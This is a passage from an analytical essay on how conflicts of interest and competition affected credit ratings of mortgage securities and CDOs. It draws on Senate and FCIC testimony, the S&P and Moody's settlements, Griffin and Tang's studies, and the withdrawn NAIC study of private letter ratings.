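The agencies spent little on their RMBS models, so they would have lacked useful loan data even if issuers had hidden nothing. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the final report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its model from 2002 to 2006. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and another 2.9 million in 2005, but said that none of it gave usable results before 2006. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's RMBS ratings until 2005, blamed management for not paying for the analysis. He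 explained that S&P often rated 92 percent or more of the market, so a better model would not have added to its revenue.

Analysts also let known problems pass. In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked whether loans from Fremont, a subprime lender with a poor record, needed special attention in a Goldman Sachs deal. A supervisor replied that S&P didn't treat them any differently. S&P and Moody's both rated the deal in March, and two of its five AAA tranches later fell 17 notches.

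### What Clayton offered, and to whom

Banks had better information about the loans because they paid for it. Clayton Holdings reviewed samples of home loans for banks considering buying them. It compared each loan with the lender's guidelines and any extra limits the bank had set. Vicki Beal told the Commission on Clayton's behalf that clients chose the sample, decided the scope of the review and owned the reports (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). Clayton charged a standard fee per loan, whatever it found. In Bolton and colleagues' model, such a fee removes the motive to lie, but clients still controlled what Clayton examined and who read the results.

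*Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Mehta, 2010) reproduces the transcript of the hearing where D. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, and Beal discussed the results of Clayton's loan reviews. Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans from January 2006 to June 2007. It found that 54 percent met the guidelines, 18 percent fell short but had compensating strengths, and 28 percent, about 255,000 loans, failed.

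Clients waived in 39 percent of the loans that Clayton had failed. By Beal's explanation, these were 11 percent of all the loans in the sample, which fits the other figures, since 39 percent of the 28 percent that failed is about 11 percent. Clients would then have accepted about 100,000 failed loans, and about 17 percent of the sample would have stayed rejected. At the hearing, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, instead spoke as if 11 percent of the loans still failed after the waivers.

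Clients usually had Clayton check about a tenth of a pool. Angelides scaled the results up to some 9 million loans and estimated that 2.3 million of them would initially have failed. That estimate is reliable only if the samples were random. Beal testified in writing that clients sometimes picked loans that worried them, generally without telling Clayton. In those cases the unchecked loans were probably better than the checked ones, but Johnson agreed with Angelides that the banks did nothing about the unchecked loans.

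Johnson had also heard that sellers put rejected loans into later pools until a bank accepted them. If the next bank checked a random tenth of its pool, a rejected loan would have a 90 percent chance of not being checked.

Banks used Clayton's findings to bargain over the price of the loans. Johnson did not know of any prospectus that passed the findings on to investors. Banks could be held liable for a loan that broke consumer-lending regulations, so most clients would refuse to buy it, Johnson said, but they were willing to negotiate over a loan that only failed the lender's credit guidelines.

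Johnson testified that Clayton met S&P and Fitch in 2006 and Moody's executives in 2007, and offered them its exception-tracking system, which recorded why loans failed and whether clients waived the failures. According to Johnson, all three agencies liked the idea but none adopted it. Beal knew of no exception reports that had gone to the agencies, so the testimony doesn't show that they saw Clayton's failure rates and ignored them.

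A week after the hearing, Clayton's chief executive wrote to the Commission that the company had never shared client data with any agency and had held the meetings only to market its products. The Huffington Post, which obtained the letter, pointed out that Johnson had never claimed to have shared client reports. Both accounts can be true if the agencies turned down a product that could have given them the data. Johnson also said that Clayton could not produce its combined figures until 2007, so S&P and Fitch could not have seen them at the 2006 meetings.

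The agencies' motive for not adopting the system is less certain. Johnson thought that any agency that adopted it would probably have lost business to the others, but he had tried and failed to sell it to them. He also gave a more innocent reason: the type of deal Clayton worked on made up only about a fifth of the market. In November 2007 an S&P employee, discussing closer reviews of lenders and other third parties, wrote: "Should have been doing this all along."

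### Replacing analysts and threatening to leave

Banks chose which agencies to hire, and some also tried to choose the analyst. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who analysed deals at Moody's, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and then Merrill Lynch asked Moody's to take him off their deals. Years later a Goldman Sachs team leader praised his thoroughness and asked for a different lawyer. Michalek's superior at the time corroborated the claim. Yuri Yoshizawa, a senior managing director at Moody's, told the Subcommittee that banks always pressed for such changes and that she had removed analysts from some banks' deals. She said she did this to protect the analysts from abusive bankers. When asked, she could not recall ever barring the banker instead.

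These requests could affect more than one deal. Michalek said that Brian Clarkson, newly promoted to run structured finance at Moody's, asked in a meeting to be convinced not to fire him. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed subprime CDO ratings there, spoke of an "unspoken understanding" that a manager who lost market share would lose the job. Michalek and Kolchinsky were criticising a company they had left, but Moody's own emails confirm that it closely tracked market share.

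Bankers sometimes explicitly threatened to leave. In 2006 a UBS banker heard that S&P planned a stricter RMBS model and warned that the change "may force us to do moodyfitch only cdos". A Nomura banker wrote in 2005 that he would "rather not drop S&P" from an upcoming deal and asked the agency to review the approval process. S&P's analysts hesitated, then recommended approval. They had reason to take such threats seriously, because in 2004 S&P had lost a large Mizuho deal to Moody's after demanding at least 10 percent more protection against losses.

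It is harder to tell how often banks acted on these threats. In October 2007 a Moody's manager worried that the company's share of CDO deals had dropped to 94 percent, from more than 98 percent in earlier quarters. Shares this high could mean that the threats were mostly empty, or that Moody's usually conceded enough to keep the deal.

### Market share and the rating models

Changing a rating model affects more investors than making a concession on one deal, because the change applies to every deal rated with the model. In August 2004 S&P staff planned a meeting about adjusting their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in RMBS research, wrote that S&P could have released a new model months earlier "if we didn't have to massage" the figures for riskier mortgages "to preserve market share". Some staff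 resisted, including one who wrote in a June 2005 email that "screwing with criteria" to win a deal was a bad idea that put the whole company at risk.

In the summer of 2005, S&P seemed ready to introduce E3, a stricter CDO model, but it took more than a year to do so. One obstacle was what to do about existing deals, many of which might have failed the new test. Bankers also had deals in progress, and in February 2006 a Citigroup banker told S&P that the bank would gladly comply with the new model if its deal passed, but would "ask for an exception" if it failed.

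The agencies eventually tightened their standards for new subprime RMBS. In July 2006 S&P began to require 40 percent more protection against losses, and Moody's settled on about 30 percent more. But neither retested the securities it had already rated, even though many contained the same kinds of loans. Both told the Subcommittee that borrowers' actual payment records were a better guide than a model, but many of the loans were less than a year old and had little payment record. Several S&P managers and analysts said in interviews that the real reasons were a lack of staff and the fear of disrupting the market.

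Understaffing at the rating agencies also gave banks an advantage in negotiations. A Moody's analyst recalled that seven lawyers handled 40 to 60 CDOs a year in 1999, while about twelve handled more than 600 in 2006. That is a rise from fewer than ten deals per lawyer to about fifty. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports the SEC's finding that two agencies issued some ratings with problems raised in the analysis still unresolved. Analysts short of time would grant an exception "for this deal only", and the bank would cite it as a precedent on the next one.

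An analyst working on Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a UBS deal, complained that the banker had refused three times to model the cash flows according to S&P's criteria. An S&P senior director wrote, "Deals likely not to perform." One tranche was failing S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. The analysts kept working on it until they found a mistake in their own modelling that had made the result too harsh, and the deal passed. S&P rated it in April 2007 and gave eight of its nine tranches investment grade. Within six months Moody's had cut all but one to junk.

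The correction may have been sound. But analysts who look for mistakes mainly when a deal fails will tend to find those that hurt the issuer and miss those that help it, so ratings would drift upwards even if every correction were right.

### The agencies' defence

*Rating agencies defend subprime role before Congress* reports that Moody's and S&P first blamed events that, they said, nobody could have predicted from historical data. At the 2010 Senate hearing, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said the company had seen lending standards loosen and had built its "more unfavorable views" into its ratings, according to National Mortgage News' *Before Congress, Rating Agencies Defend Actions*. These defences are consistent, since an agency can notice a risk and still badly underestimate it.

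The files contain some evidence of honest error. Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, told the Subcommittee that S&P had set the correlation between RMBS defaults at 40 out of 100, when the crisis suggested 80 or 90. S&P had assumed 30 for corporate bonds and chose a higher figure for RMBS because it believed they were more likely to default together. Gary Witt, who managed CDO analysts at Moody's, pushed for better correlation assumptions and got only part of what he wanted. Witt said that in 2005 he did not think Moody's was getting these ratings wrong, though he did think it was spending far too little on making them accurate.

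S&P also cited the SEC's examination, which it said had found no compromise of its standards. The examination carries some weight because the SEC's staff had access to internal records and no stake in defending the agencies. But according to Investment Executive's *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies disclosure to investors*, the same examination found that none of the three agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. Without such procedures, it is hard to tell whether an agency departed from its standards.

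A stronger defence is that a few embarrassing emails, picked from a huge number, are weak evidence about the average rating. The Subcommittee's 100 exhibits were fewer than one in a thousand of the documents it reviewed for the ratings inquiry, and it chose them because they showed problems. An excerpt can also mislead by leaving out the reply. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee on the assumption that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The Subcommittee's 2010 memorandum quotes this as an example of how revenue could affect ratings. Its final report adds Moody's reply that analytical outcomes "should be independent of any fee discussions". Merrill's banker clearly tried to link the fee to the ratings, but the exchange is poor evidence that Moody's agreed.

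Still, some of the evidence doesn't depend on which emails the staff picked. McDaniel, Yoshizawa and S&P's Susan Barnes all agreed under questioning that ratings shopping happened. Moody's chief credit officer had warned McDaniel in October 2007 that bankers' arguments could affect analysts' judgement, "sometimes improving it, other times degrading it", and that the emphasis on market share added to the risk.

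### What S&P and Moody's later admitted

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that it had decided when to test and release updates to its CDO model based partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. It did not admit to breaking the law. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. It acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities using a more lenient standard than the one it had published, and had not announced this to the market as a whole. It also did not admit liability.

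S&P's acknowledgement is better evidence than any single email, because its lawyers had reason to keep it narrow and it concerns a model used across a class of securities. Together with the testimony, it establishes that issuers could, and sometimes did, influence ratings because the agencies needed their business. Neither settlement shows how many ratings would have been lower without this influence, or by how much. From 2004 to 2007 S&P rated more than 5,700 RMBS deals and 835 CDOs, and the published emails concern a small fraction of them. To estimate how often pressure worked, researchers would need to include the deals that nobody argued about, and compare each rating with the one the agency would have given if it had not needed the business.

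## Statistical studies of mortgage-era credit ratings

Griffin and Tang compared the ratings that one agency gave to 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. That output shows what the agency's method implied before a committee exercised judgement. It is a useful substitute for the rating the agency would have given if it had not needed the client's business, because nobody can observe that rating. Griffin and Tang did not name the agency, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) identifies it as S&P.

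The figures given here for the size of the gap come from the 2009 working paper. When Griffin and Tang published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012, they repeated the sample size and the main pattern in the abstract. They did not include the average gap, the share of CDOs with a gap in the issuer's favour or the breakdown by fifths there, so those numbers are supported only by the working paper.

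### What the model allowed and what the agency issued

The model can justify as AAA only the share of a CDO that remains after the scenario default rate (SDR) for that grade. Griffin and Tang call the difference between this share and the real one the adjustment:

adjustment = share rated AAA − (1 − SDR).

The adjustment was positive for 84 percent of the CDOs. On average, 63.4 percent of a CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5 percent AAA. This difference of 12.1 percentage points made the AAA tranche 19 percent larger than it would have been under the model.

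| CDOs, sorted by what the model allowed | Model's AAA share (%) | Adjustment (points) | Share issued as AAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6 | 26.8 | 69.4 |
| All | 63.4 | 12.1 | 75.5 |
| Highest fifth | about 85 | about 0 | 85.3 |

In a $100 million pool with the average figures for the lowest fifth, $42.6 million of the notes could be rated AAA under the model, and their holders would lose nothing until the pool had lost $57.4 million. The agency rated $69.4 million AAA, so holders were protected against only the first $30.6 million of losses. The adjustment removed nearly half the protection and let the bank sell another $26.8 million of notes as AAA. Among CDOs made from slices of other CDOs, the AAA share for the lowest fifth rose from 29 percent under the model to 76 percent after the adjustment.

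The share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA varied much less than the share its model implied, as if the market expected a AAA tranche of a certain size and the adjustment made up the difference. Part of this pattern comes from how the adjustment is calculated. It is the actual AAA share minus the model's figure, so any random error in that figure will make CDOs with low model figures appear to get larger adjustments. But random error would not make 84 percent of the adjustments positive, or explain why the average adjustment rose every year after 2004, to 18.2 points in 2007.

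The agencies have always said that a committee decides each rating and that the model is only one input. The committee may also consider the manager's experience, insurance on the notes or a credit line for emergencies. Griffin and Tang tested whether such features explained the adjustments. The model's AAA share accounted for about half of the variation between CDOs, while the manager's record, insurance and credit lines together accounted for less than one additional percent. CDOs with more collateral behind their notes should have received larger adjustments, but they received smaller ones. For 408 CDOs, Griffin and Tang also checked the separate simulation of whether cash would arrive in time to pay each tranche. CDOs that passed this test by a wider margin did not receive larger adjustments either.

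CDOs with large adjustments did worse than the others. Griffin and Tang followed the AAA tranches until the end of July 2009 and controlled for the type of CDO, its year and its other features. Their results imply that an adjustment ten points larger went with about 21 percent higher odds of a deeper downgrade. The committee may still have relied on something that no database records, but if it was a good reason, CDOs with large adjustments should have held up at least as well as the others. The results are strong evidence against the idea that the analysts' judgement improved on the model, though they do not show why the analysts made the adjustments.

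Griffin and Tang also found a second, smaller departure from the agency's standards. The agency publishes the probability of failure it allows for each grade. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA ratings met only the published standard for AA, which added about 2.7 points to the average AAA share. The agency was stricter than its published standard for grades below BBB, where there were far fewer notes to sell. Around 1 April 2007, it began to apply the published AAA standard to new CDOs but kept the looser one for existing CDOs. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. A mistaken forecast of house prices cannot explain this departure, because the agency sets the allowed probability rather than forecasting it.

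Griffin and Tang estimate that without either departure, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB and the AAA notes in the sample would have been worth about $86 billion less. They re-rated the tranches with their own simulation, which is slightly stricter than the agency's model. A rough check with the agency's figures gives a similar answer. The agency's model required 14.4 points more protection for AAA than for BBB, and the two departures add up to 14.8 points.

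### Shopping or catering

Griffin and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's because data from one agency cannot show whether competition caused the adjustments. Their test separates shopping from catering. If issuers shop between honest agencies, a AAA from only one suggests that the other would not give it, so CDOs with two AAA ratings should perform better than those with one. If the agencies cater to issuers by loosening their standards to match each other, a second AAA is little evidence of quality.

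Investors seemed to value a second rating. In a sample of 1,085 CDOs with price data, they demanded about 0.04 percentage points more interest on AAA notes rated by only one of the two agencies than on those rated by both. For the issuer of an average AAA tranche, that difference was worth about $1.5 million over seven years, roughly three times the typical fee for a rating.

But the CDOs with both ratings did worse. Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs and counted "events of default", formal notices that a CDO has broken a condition in its prospectus, such as a promise to pay interest on time. After controls for collateral, year and initial yield, the odds of such a notice for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies were 0.37 times the odds for those rated by both. The result does not depend on either agency's willingness to downgrade its own ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp's model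 of shopping among honest agencies does not predict that CDOs with both ratings would do worse.

The comparison is limited because only 11.1 percent of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and the gap comes mostly from CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. Among earlier CDOs, those with two ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better. Issuers may also have sought two ratings for their weakest CDOs to reassure buyers. If so, the second rating did not make those CDOs worse, but it is still surprising that an honest second agency would so rarely refuse.

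When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other did too for 96.3 percent of such tranches by value. But Griffin and colleagues compared the agencies' inputs for 716 CDOs and found that their estimates of default probability for the same CDO differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the AAA shares differed by 6 percentage points on average, and Moody's assumptions were more lenient for 63 percent of the CDOs.

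The agencies' adjustments narrowed the gap between their models' results. When Moody's model allowed ten points more AAA than S&P's, S&P's adjustment was about seven points larger. When S&P's model allowed ten points more, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points larger. The agencies did not discuss these assessments with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other would accept.

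S&P's committee might also have moved towards Moody's for an innocent reason, by considering real features of a CDO that Moody's model already captured. It would then have moved in both directions, lowering its AAA share when Moody's model was stricter. If the agencies were catering to bankers, they would have moved mainly upwards, since bankers don't threaten to leave over a rating that is too high. Griffin and colleagues found that the upward pull was stronger than the downward pull for both agencies, but after full controls the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

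They suggest that bankers usually sized the AAA tranche to fit Moody's model, which would move S&P's figure up in some deals and down in others. The final tranches were closer to Moody's model, differing from it by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 for S&P's. The explanation is plausible, but it makes catering harder to refute, because almost any movement by S&P would now fit. They also had to reconstruct Moody's results from its published method, because Moody's did not disclose them.

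The later downgrades are more convincing evidence. An adjustment one standard deviation larger nearly doubled the odds that S&P would later cut a AAA tranche further, and raised them by 32 to 42 percent for Moody's. S&P also tended to cut more deeply than Moody's where it had first judged the collateral to be riskier than Moody's did. It is hard to see why S&P's later ratings would move back towards its original view if it had set that view aside for good reasons.

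Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, reached a different result about the number of ratings. They checked which of 30,499 tranches of mortgage and other securities, held as collateral by 534 CDOs, had been downgraded by January 2008. After controlling for year and type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Those rated only by S&P fared worst. Both findings are consistent with issuers choosing only the most lenient agency.

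An episode from 2005 shows how issuers can shop for favourable ratings even if the rating agency is honest. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. When S&P updated its criteria that December, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, 14 of which had ratings from S&P alone. An analyst at Nomura, quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz, thought the issuers of those 14 had probably shopped for ratings. S&P may have sincerely believed its assumption, but issuers could still see that it favoured them.

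However, this result depends heavily on the controls. In the raw data, 12.8 percent of tranches with one rating were downgraded, compared with 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three. The downgrade rate probably rose with the number of ratings because about three quarters of the tranches with three ratings were home equity securities, which did especially badly. Among AAA tranches, having one rating rather than two raised the probability of a downgrade by 13.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another. The probability did not detectably depend on which agency had given the AAA.

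The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data include 1,836 tranches with only one rating, of which about three quarters were residential mortgage securities and only 35 belonged to CDOs. Griffin and colleagues studied CDOs and followed them until June 2010, by which time there had been many more downgrades. Issuers may have shopped more for ratings of mortgage securities, while the agencies may have matched each other's ratings on CDOs.

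In Benmelech and Dlugosz's data, 86 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings. They therefore doubt that shopping caused the collapse, although they think it may have contributed. But an issuer could shop and still get two ratings, because there were three large agencies. Eric Kolchinsky of Moody's told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he refused one especially questionable CDO, and the banker then went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings. The episode also shows why shopping is hard to separate from catering, since an agency has a reason to cater only if its client can shop.

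### Honest error, missed correlation and bad luck

The adjustments cannot explain the whole collapse. CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities received the smallest average adjustment in Griffin and Tang's sample, 8.1 points, yet 78.6 percent of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by mid-2009. CDOs backed by corporate loans received the largest, 16.0 points, and 30.0 percent of their AAA tranches had been downgraded. Larger adjustments went with worse downgrades within each type, but the difference between the types must have another cause. The model or its input data greatly understated the risk of mortgages.

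The most likely cause is that the agencies assumed too little default correlation. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that about 70 percent of the collateral in the average CDO they studied consisted of securities backed by home loans, and another 19 percent consisted of other CDOs, mostly exposed to housing as well. About three quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006. A nationwide fall in house prices affects nearly all of this collateral at once, and an agency that assumes too little correlation repeats the mistake in every CDO it rates with the same model.

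An agency could make that mistake without a bad motive, but the mistake was foreseeable. Benmelech and Dlugosz quote two industry experts, van Deventer and Imai, who warned in 2003 that the models in use ignored the link between economic shocks and defaults. Honest error and ratings shopping can also reinforce each other. If one agency's model is mistakenly lenient and issuers know it, that agency will win more business, and its rivals will have less reason to be careful.

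One way to separate error from incentive is to compare people who use the same model but have different reasons to please the client. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the assumptions of two divisions within a single agency, for 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the initial rating. The ratings division dealt with the banks and assigned that rating, while the surveillance division monitored the CDO afterwards.

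The surveillance division assumed a higher correlation than the first rating had for 58.6 percent of the CDOs and a lower one for 38.9 percent. It judged the collateral at least one notch worse for 36.8 percent and at least one notch better for 9.9 percent. The gap persisted in CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly complete at the first rating, which suggests that changes in the pool between the two reports did not cause it. It also appeared before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. CDOs with larger increases in assumed correlation were later downgraded more severely.

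About a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test when it was run with the surveillance division's figures, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first surveillance report. Simple ignorance cannot explain this, since the agency had the less favourable figures in its own files. But most of the error was common to both divisions. On average, the surveillance figures raised the loss in the AAA scenario by only 1.6 percentage points, from about 32.5 percent. They raised correlation by about 15 percent, whereas Richard Gugliada's account of S&P's assumptions implied that the correlation for mortgage securities should have at least doubled.

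Both divisions used the same model, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias in the model itself. The model may still have been biased, since S&P later acknowledged that business considerations had affected when it updated its CDO model.

The agencies' other defence is that nobody could have predicted the crash, which amounts to a claim of bad luck. Griffin and Tang doubt this because one estimate, based on market prices in 2003–05, implies that losses of 35 percent on an index of corporate debt should occur only once in 763 years. This argument is weak because those prices may have been as wrong as the ratings.

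Corporate bonds offer a better comparison, because the same agencies rated them. In 2002 Moody's downgraded 30 percent of the corporate bonds it rated, but the average cut was only 1.8 notches. From January to September 2008, its average cut was 2.2 notches for corporate bonds and 5.6 for structured securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer that the original structured ratings were inflated. A housing crash would hurt mortgage securities more than companies, so bad luck could also explain the larger cuts, and why so many AAA tranches failed together. It could not explain why tranches with larger adjustments tended to fall further than others of the same type and year.

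*CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) calculates that investors should have demanded much higher yields on CDO tranches than on corporate bonds with the same rating. A senior tranche tends to fail only when many borrowers default together, which is when investors can least afford the loss. An investor who treated a CDO tranche as equivalent to a corporate bond with the same rating would have overpaid, even if the agency had estimated the tranche's probability of default correctly.

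*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020) reviewed the literature on the crisis and concluded that the agencies had catered to investment banks. Griffin co-wrote three of the studies on which the case for catering in CDOs rests, so this conclusion is not independent of them. The review also blames underwriting banks for knowingly misreporting important facts about the loans behind mortgage securities. If the agencies put false data into their models, the AAA shares the models produced were already too high. The adjustments Griffin and Tang measured would then understate how far the ratings were from what honest data would have supported, although the agencies would not be to blame for all of the difference.

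## Comparisons in which the payer, the competition or the secrecy changed

The studies of CDOs show more clearly that ratings were too high than why. Researchers get closer to the cause when one condition changes for some ratings and not for others. If S&P changes whom it charges while Moody's does not, they can estimate the effect as

effect = change in S&P's ratings − change in Moody's ratings over the same period.

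If a recession makes both agencies half a notch stricter, it lowers both terms equally and cancels out in the subtraction. An event that affected only S&P at about the same time would not cancel out, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the two agencies' ratings would otherwise have moved together. Where that assumption is reasonable, the comparison is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation.

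### When S&P began to charge issuers

Moody's and S&P, the two largest rating agencies, began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970 and July 1974 respectively. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

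The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the yield investors demanded by roughly 0.10 percentage points. That saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 (more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars), which implies a bond of about $51 million. The effect is small compared with the adjustments to CDO ratings thirty years later.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This is the best answer to the objection that something else may have changed at S&P in 1974, because there is no obvious reason why a new method or a new head of ratings would have favoured those issuers in particular.

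Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. Issuers who pay may also tell an agency more. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) says that agencies consider a company's non-public information only if the company pays for its rating. If S&P already worked that way in 1974, some of the higher ratings could reflect good news that was new to it. But it is unclear why the good news would have been limited to the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest.

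Charging investors does not guarantee strict ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors bound by capital rules would like high-yield bonds to carry the ratings of safe ones. S&P's ratings rose in 1974 because issuers, the new payers, wanted high ratings more than investors did. Where investors also want high ratings, changing the payer may achieve little.

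### When new agencies entered

In models by Skreta and Veldkamp and by Bolton and colleagues, adding a rating agency can make ratings worse. Fitch's growth let economists test this on corporate bonds. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its growth varied widely across industries. In real estate, its average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006, while in a group comprising airlines, shipping, trucking and pipelines it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether S&P and Moody's ratings became more generous in industries where Fitch's share grew more.

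The researchers calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings and compared it with 19,630 yearly ratings of companies. After they controlled for year and industry, a rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a one-notch higher rating for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself and added 18 accounting measures, the effect fell to one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 percent level. In 368,811 ratings of individual bonds, about one bond in 17 gained a notch. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more reason to care about their rating.

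The ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This loss of information matters more than the rise in ratings, because investors could learn to adjust for a uniform rise but could not recover the lost information from the ratings.

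Shopping probably did not cause these changes. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot hide an unfavorable rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputation. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency has less future business to lose when a rival takes some of it, so a smaller fee is enough to tempt the agency to inflate a rating.

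The main weakness of the comparison is that Fitch chose where to grow. It may have grown most easily in industries where the older agencies already did poor work or where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profitability or demand for debt. They also found that accounting ratios predicted defaults no worse where Fitch's share was high, so defaults do not seem to have been harder to predict in those industries.

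Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition as Becker and Milbourn, but found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already removed permanent differences between industries, so the disagreement is presumably about differences that change over time. Their estimate fell by almost half when they added controls, so it is more plausible that further controls could remove the rest.

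Issuers have more power to choose who rates their structured securities than who rates their corporate bonds, because an agency can rate a corporate bond from public accounts but needs the issuer's data to rate a pool of loans. After the financial crisis, new agencies began to rate structured securities, including those backed by commercial mortgages. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that the new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones. The difference was greatest for interest-only tranches, which receive part of the interest on the loans but none of the principal.

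Flynn and Ghent also found that the established agencies' ratings became more generous as entrants gained share in a type of product, and as issuers shopped around more. They call the evidence on market share "suggestive". It is still notable, because competition apparently influenced the established agencies even when their reputations were extremely poor and inflating their ratings would have earned them little extra in fees.

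The entry of a new agency has had different effects in other markets. Research cited by Becker and Milbourn found that insurance company ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had served alone. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* offers a theoretical reason: a monopoly agency groups companies of differing quality into broad classes and leaves some unrated, so a newcomer can win clients by drawing finer distinctions rather than by being lenient. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* compared government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the smaller agency DBRS did. How a newcomer tries to win business seems to matter more than the number of agencies.

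### Private letter ratings and the NAIC's withdrawn study

A private letter rating goes only to the issuer and selected investors. US life insurers use these ratings to show regulators how risky their bonds are, which determines how much capital they must hold in case of losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate insurance regulation, translates an agency's rating into its own designation and gives private ratings the same weight as public ones. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives the example of a $100 million bond rated BBB. An insurer must hold about $1.5 million against it, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB-plus, two notches lower. The article also reports that three agencies (Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS) issue most of the private ratings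 life insurers use.

Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, when they made up about 12 percent of the insurers' bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The three major agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

The NAIC has an office that grades some securities itself. NAIC analysts looked at 109 securities that moved in 2023 from a grade by this office to a private letter rating. About 97 percent of them received a better designation, by 2.74 notches on average, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average difference in 2020 was 2.375 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* adds that the gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, and that 17 securities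 moved from below investment grade to investment grade.

Both graders assessed the same securities, so differences between bonds cannot explain the gap. But an insurer has little reason to move a security to a private rating that is no better than its existing grade, so nearly all the changes would be upward even if private ratings were no higher on average. The 2.74 notches therefore measure how much insurers gained on the securities they moved, and probably overstate the inflation in a typical private rating.

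KBRA, which sells private ratings, objected that the 109 securities were a tiny sample of the 8,152 privately rated ones that insurers held (1.3 percent). How the sample was selected matters more than its size, since 109 securities drawn at random would be enough to detect a gap of nearly three notches. KBRA made this objection while attacking Fitch, a competitor that had used the NAIC's figures to argue that smaller agencies inflate their ratings.

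The NAIC later took the study off its website. In a notice dated 15 May 2025, the NAIC (2025) said the report would undergo "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented", and that it was considering how readers might misconstrue or misuse such information. It did not identify an error. By June 2026 it had not published a new version.

The date of the withdrawal affects KBRA's complaint. KBRA says the NAIC had already withdrawn the study when Fitch first used it in December 2024, and The DESK dates the withdrawal to August 2024. If the date on the notice is right, however, Fitch's first report came out before the withdrawal, and only the republication on 19 May 2025 came after it.

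### How much risk the private ratings conceal

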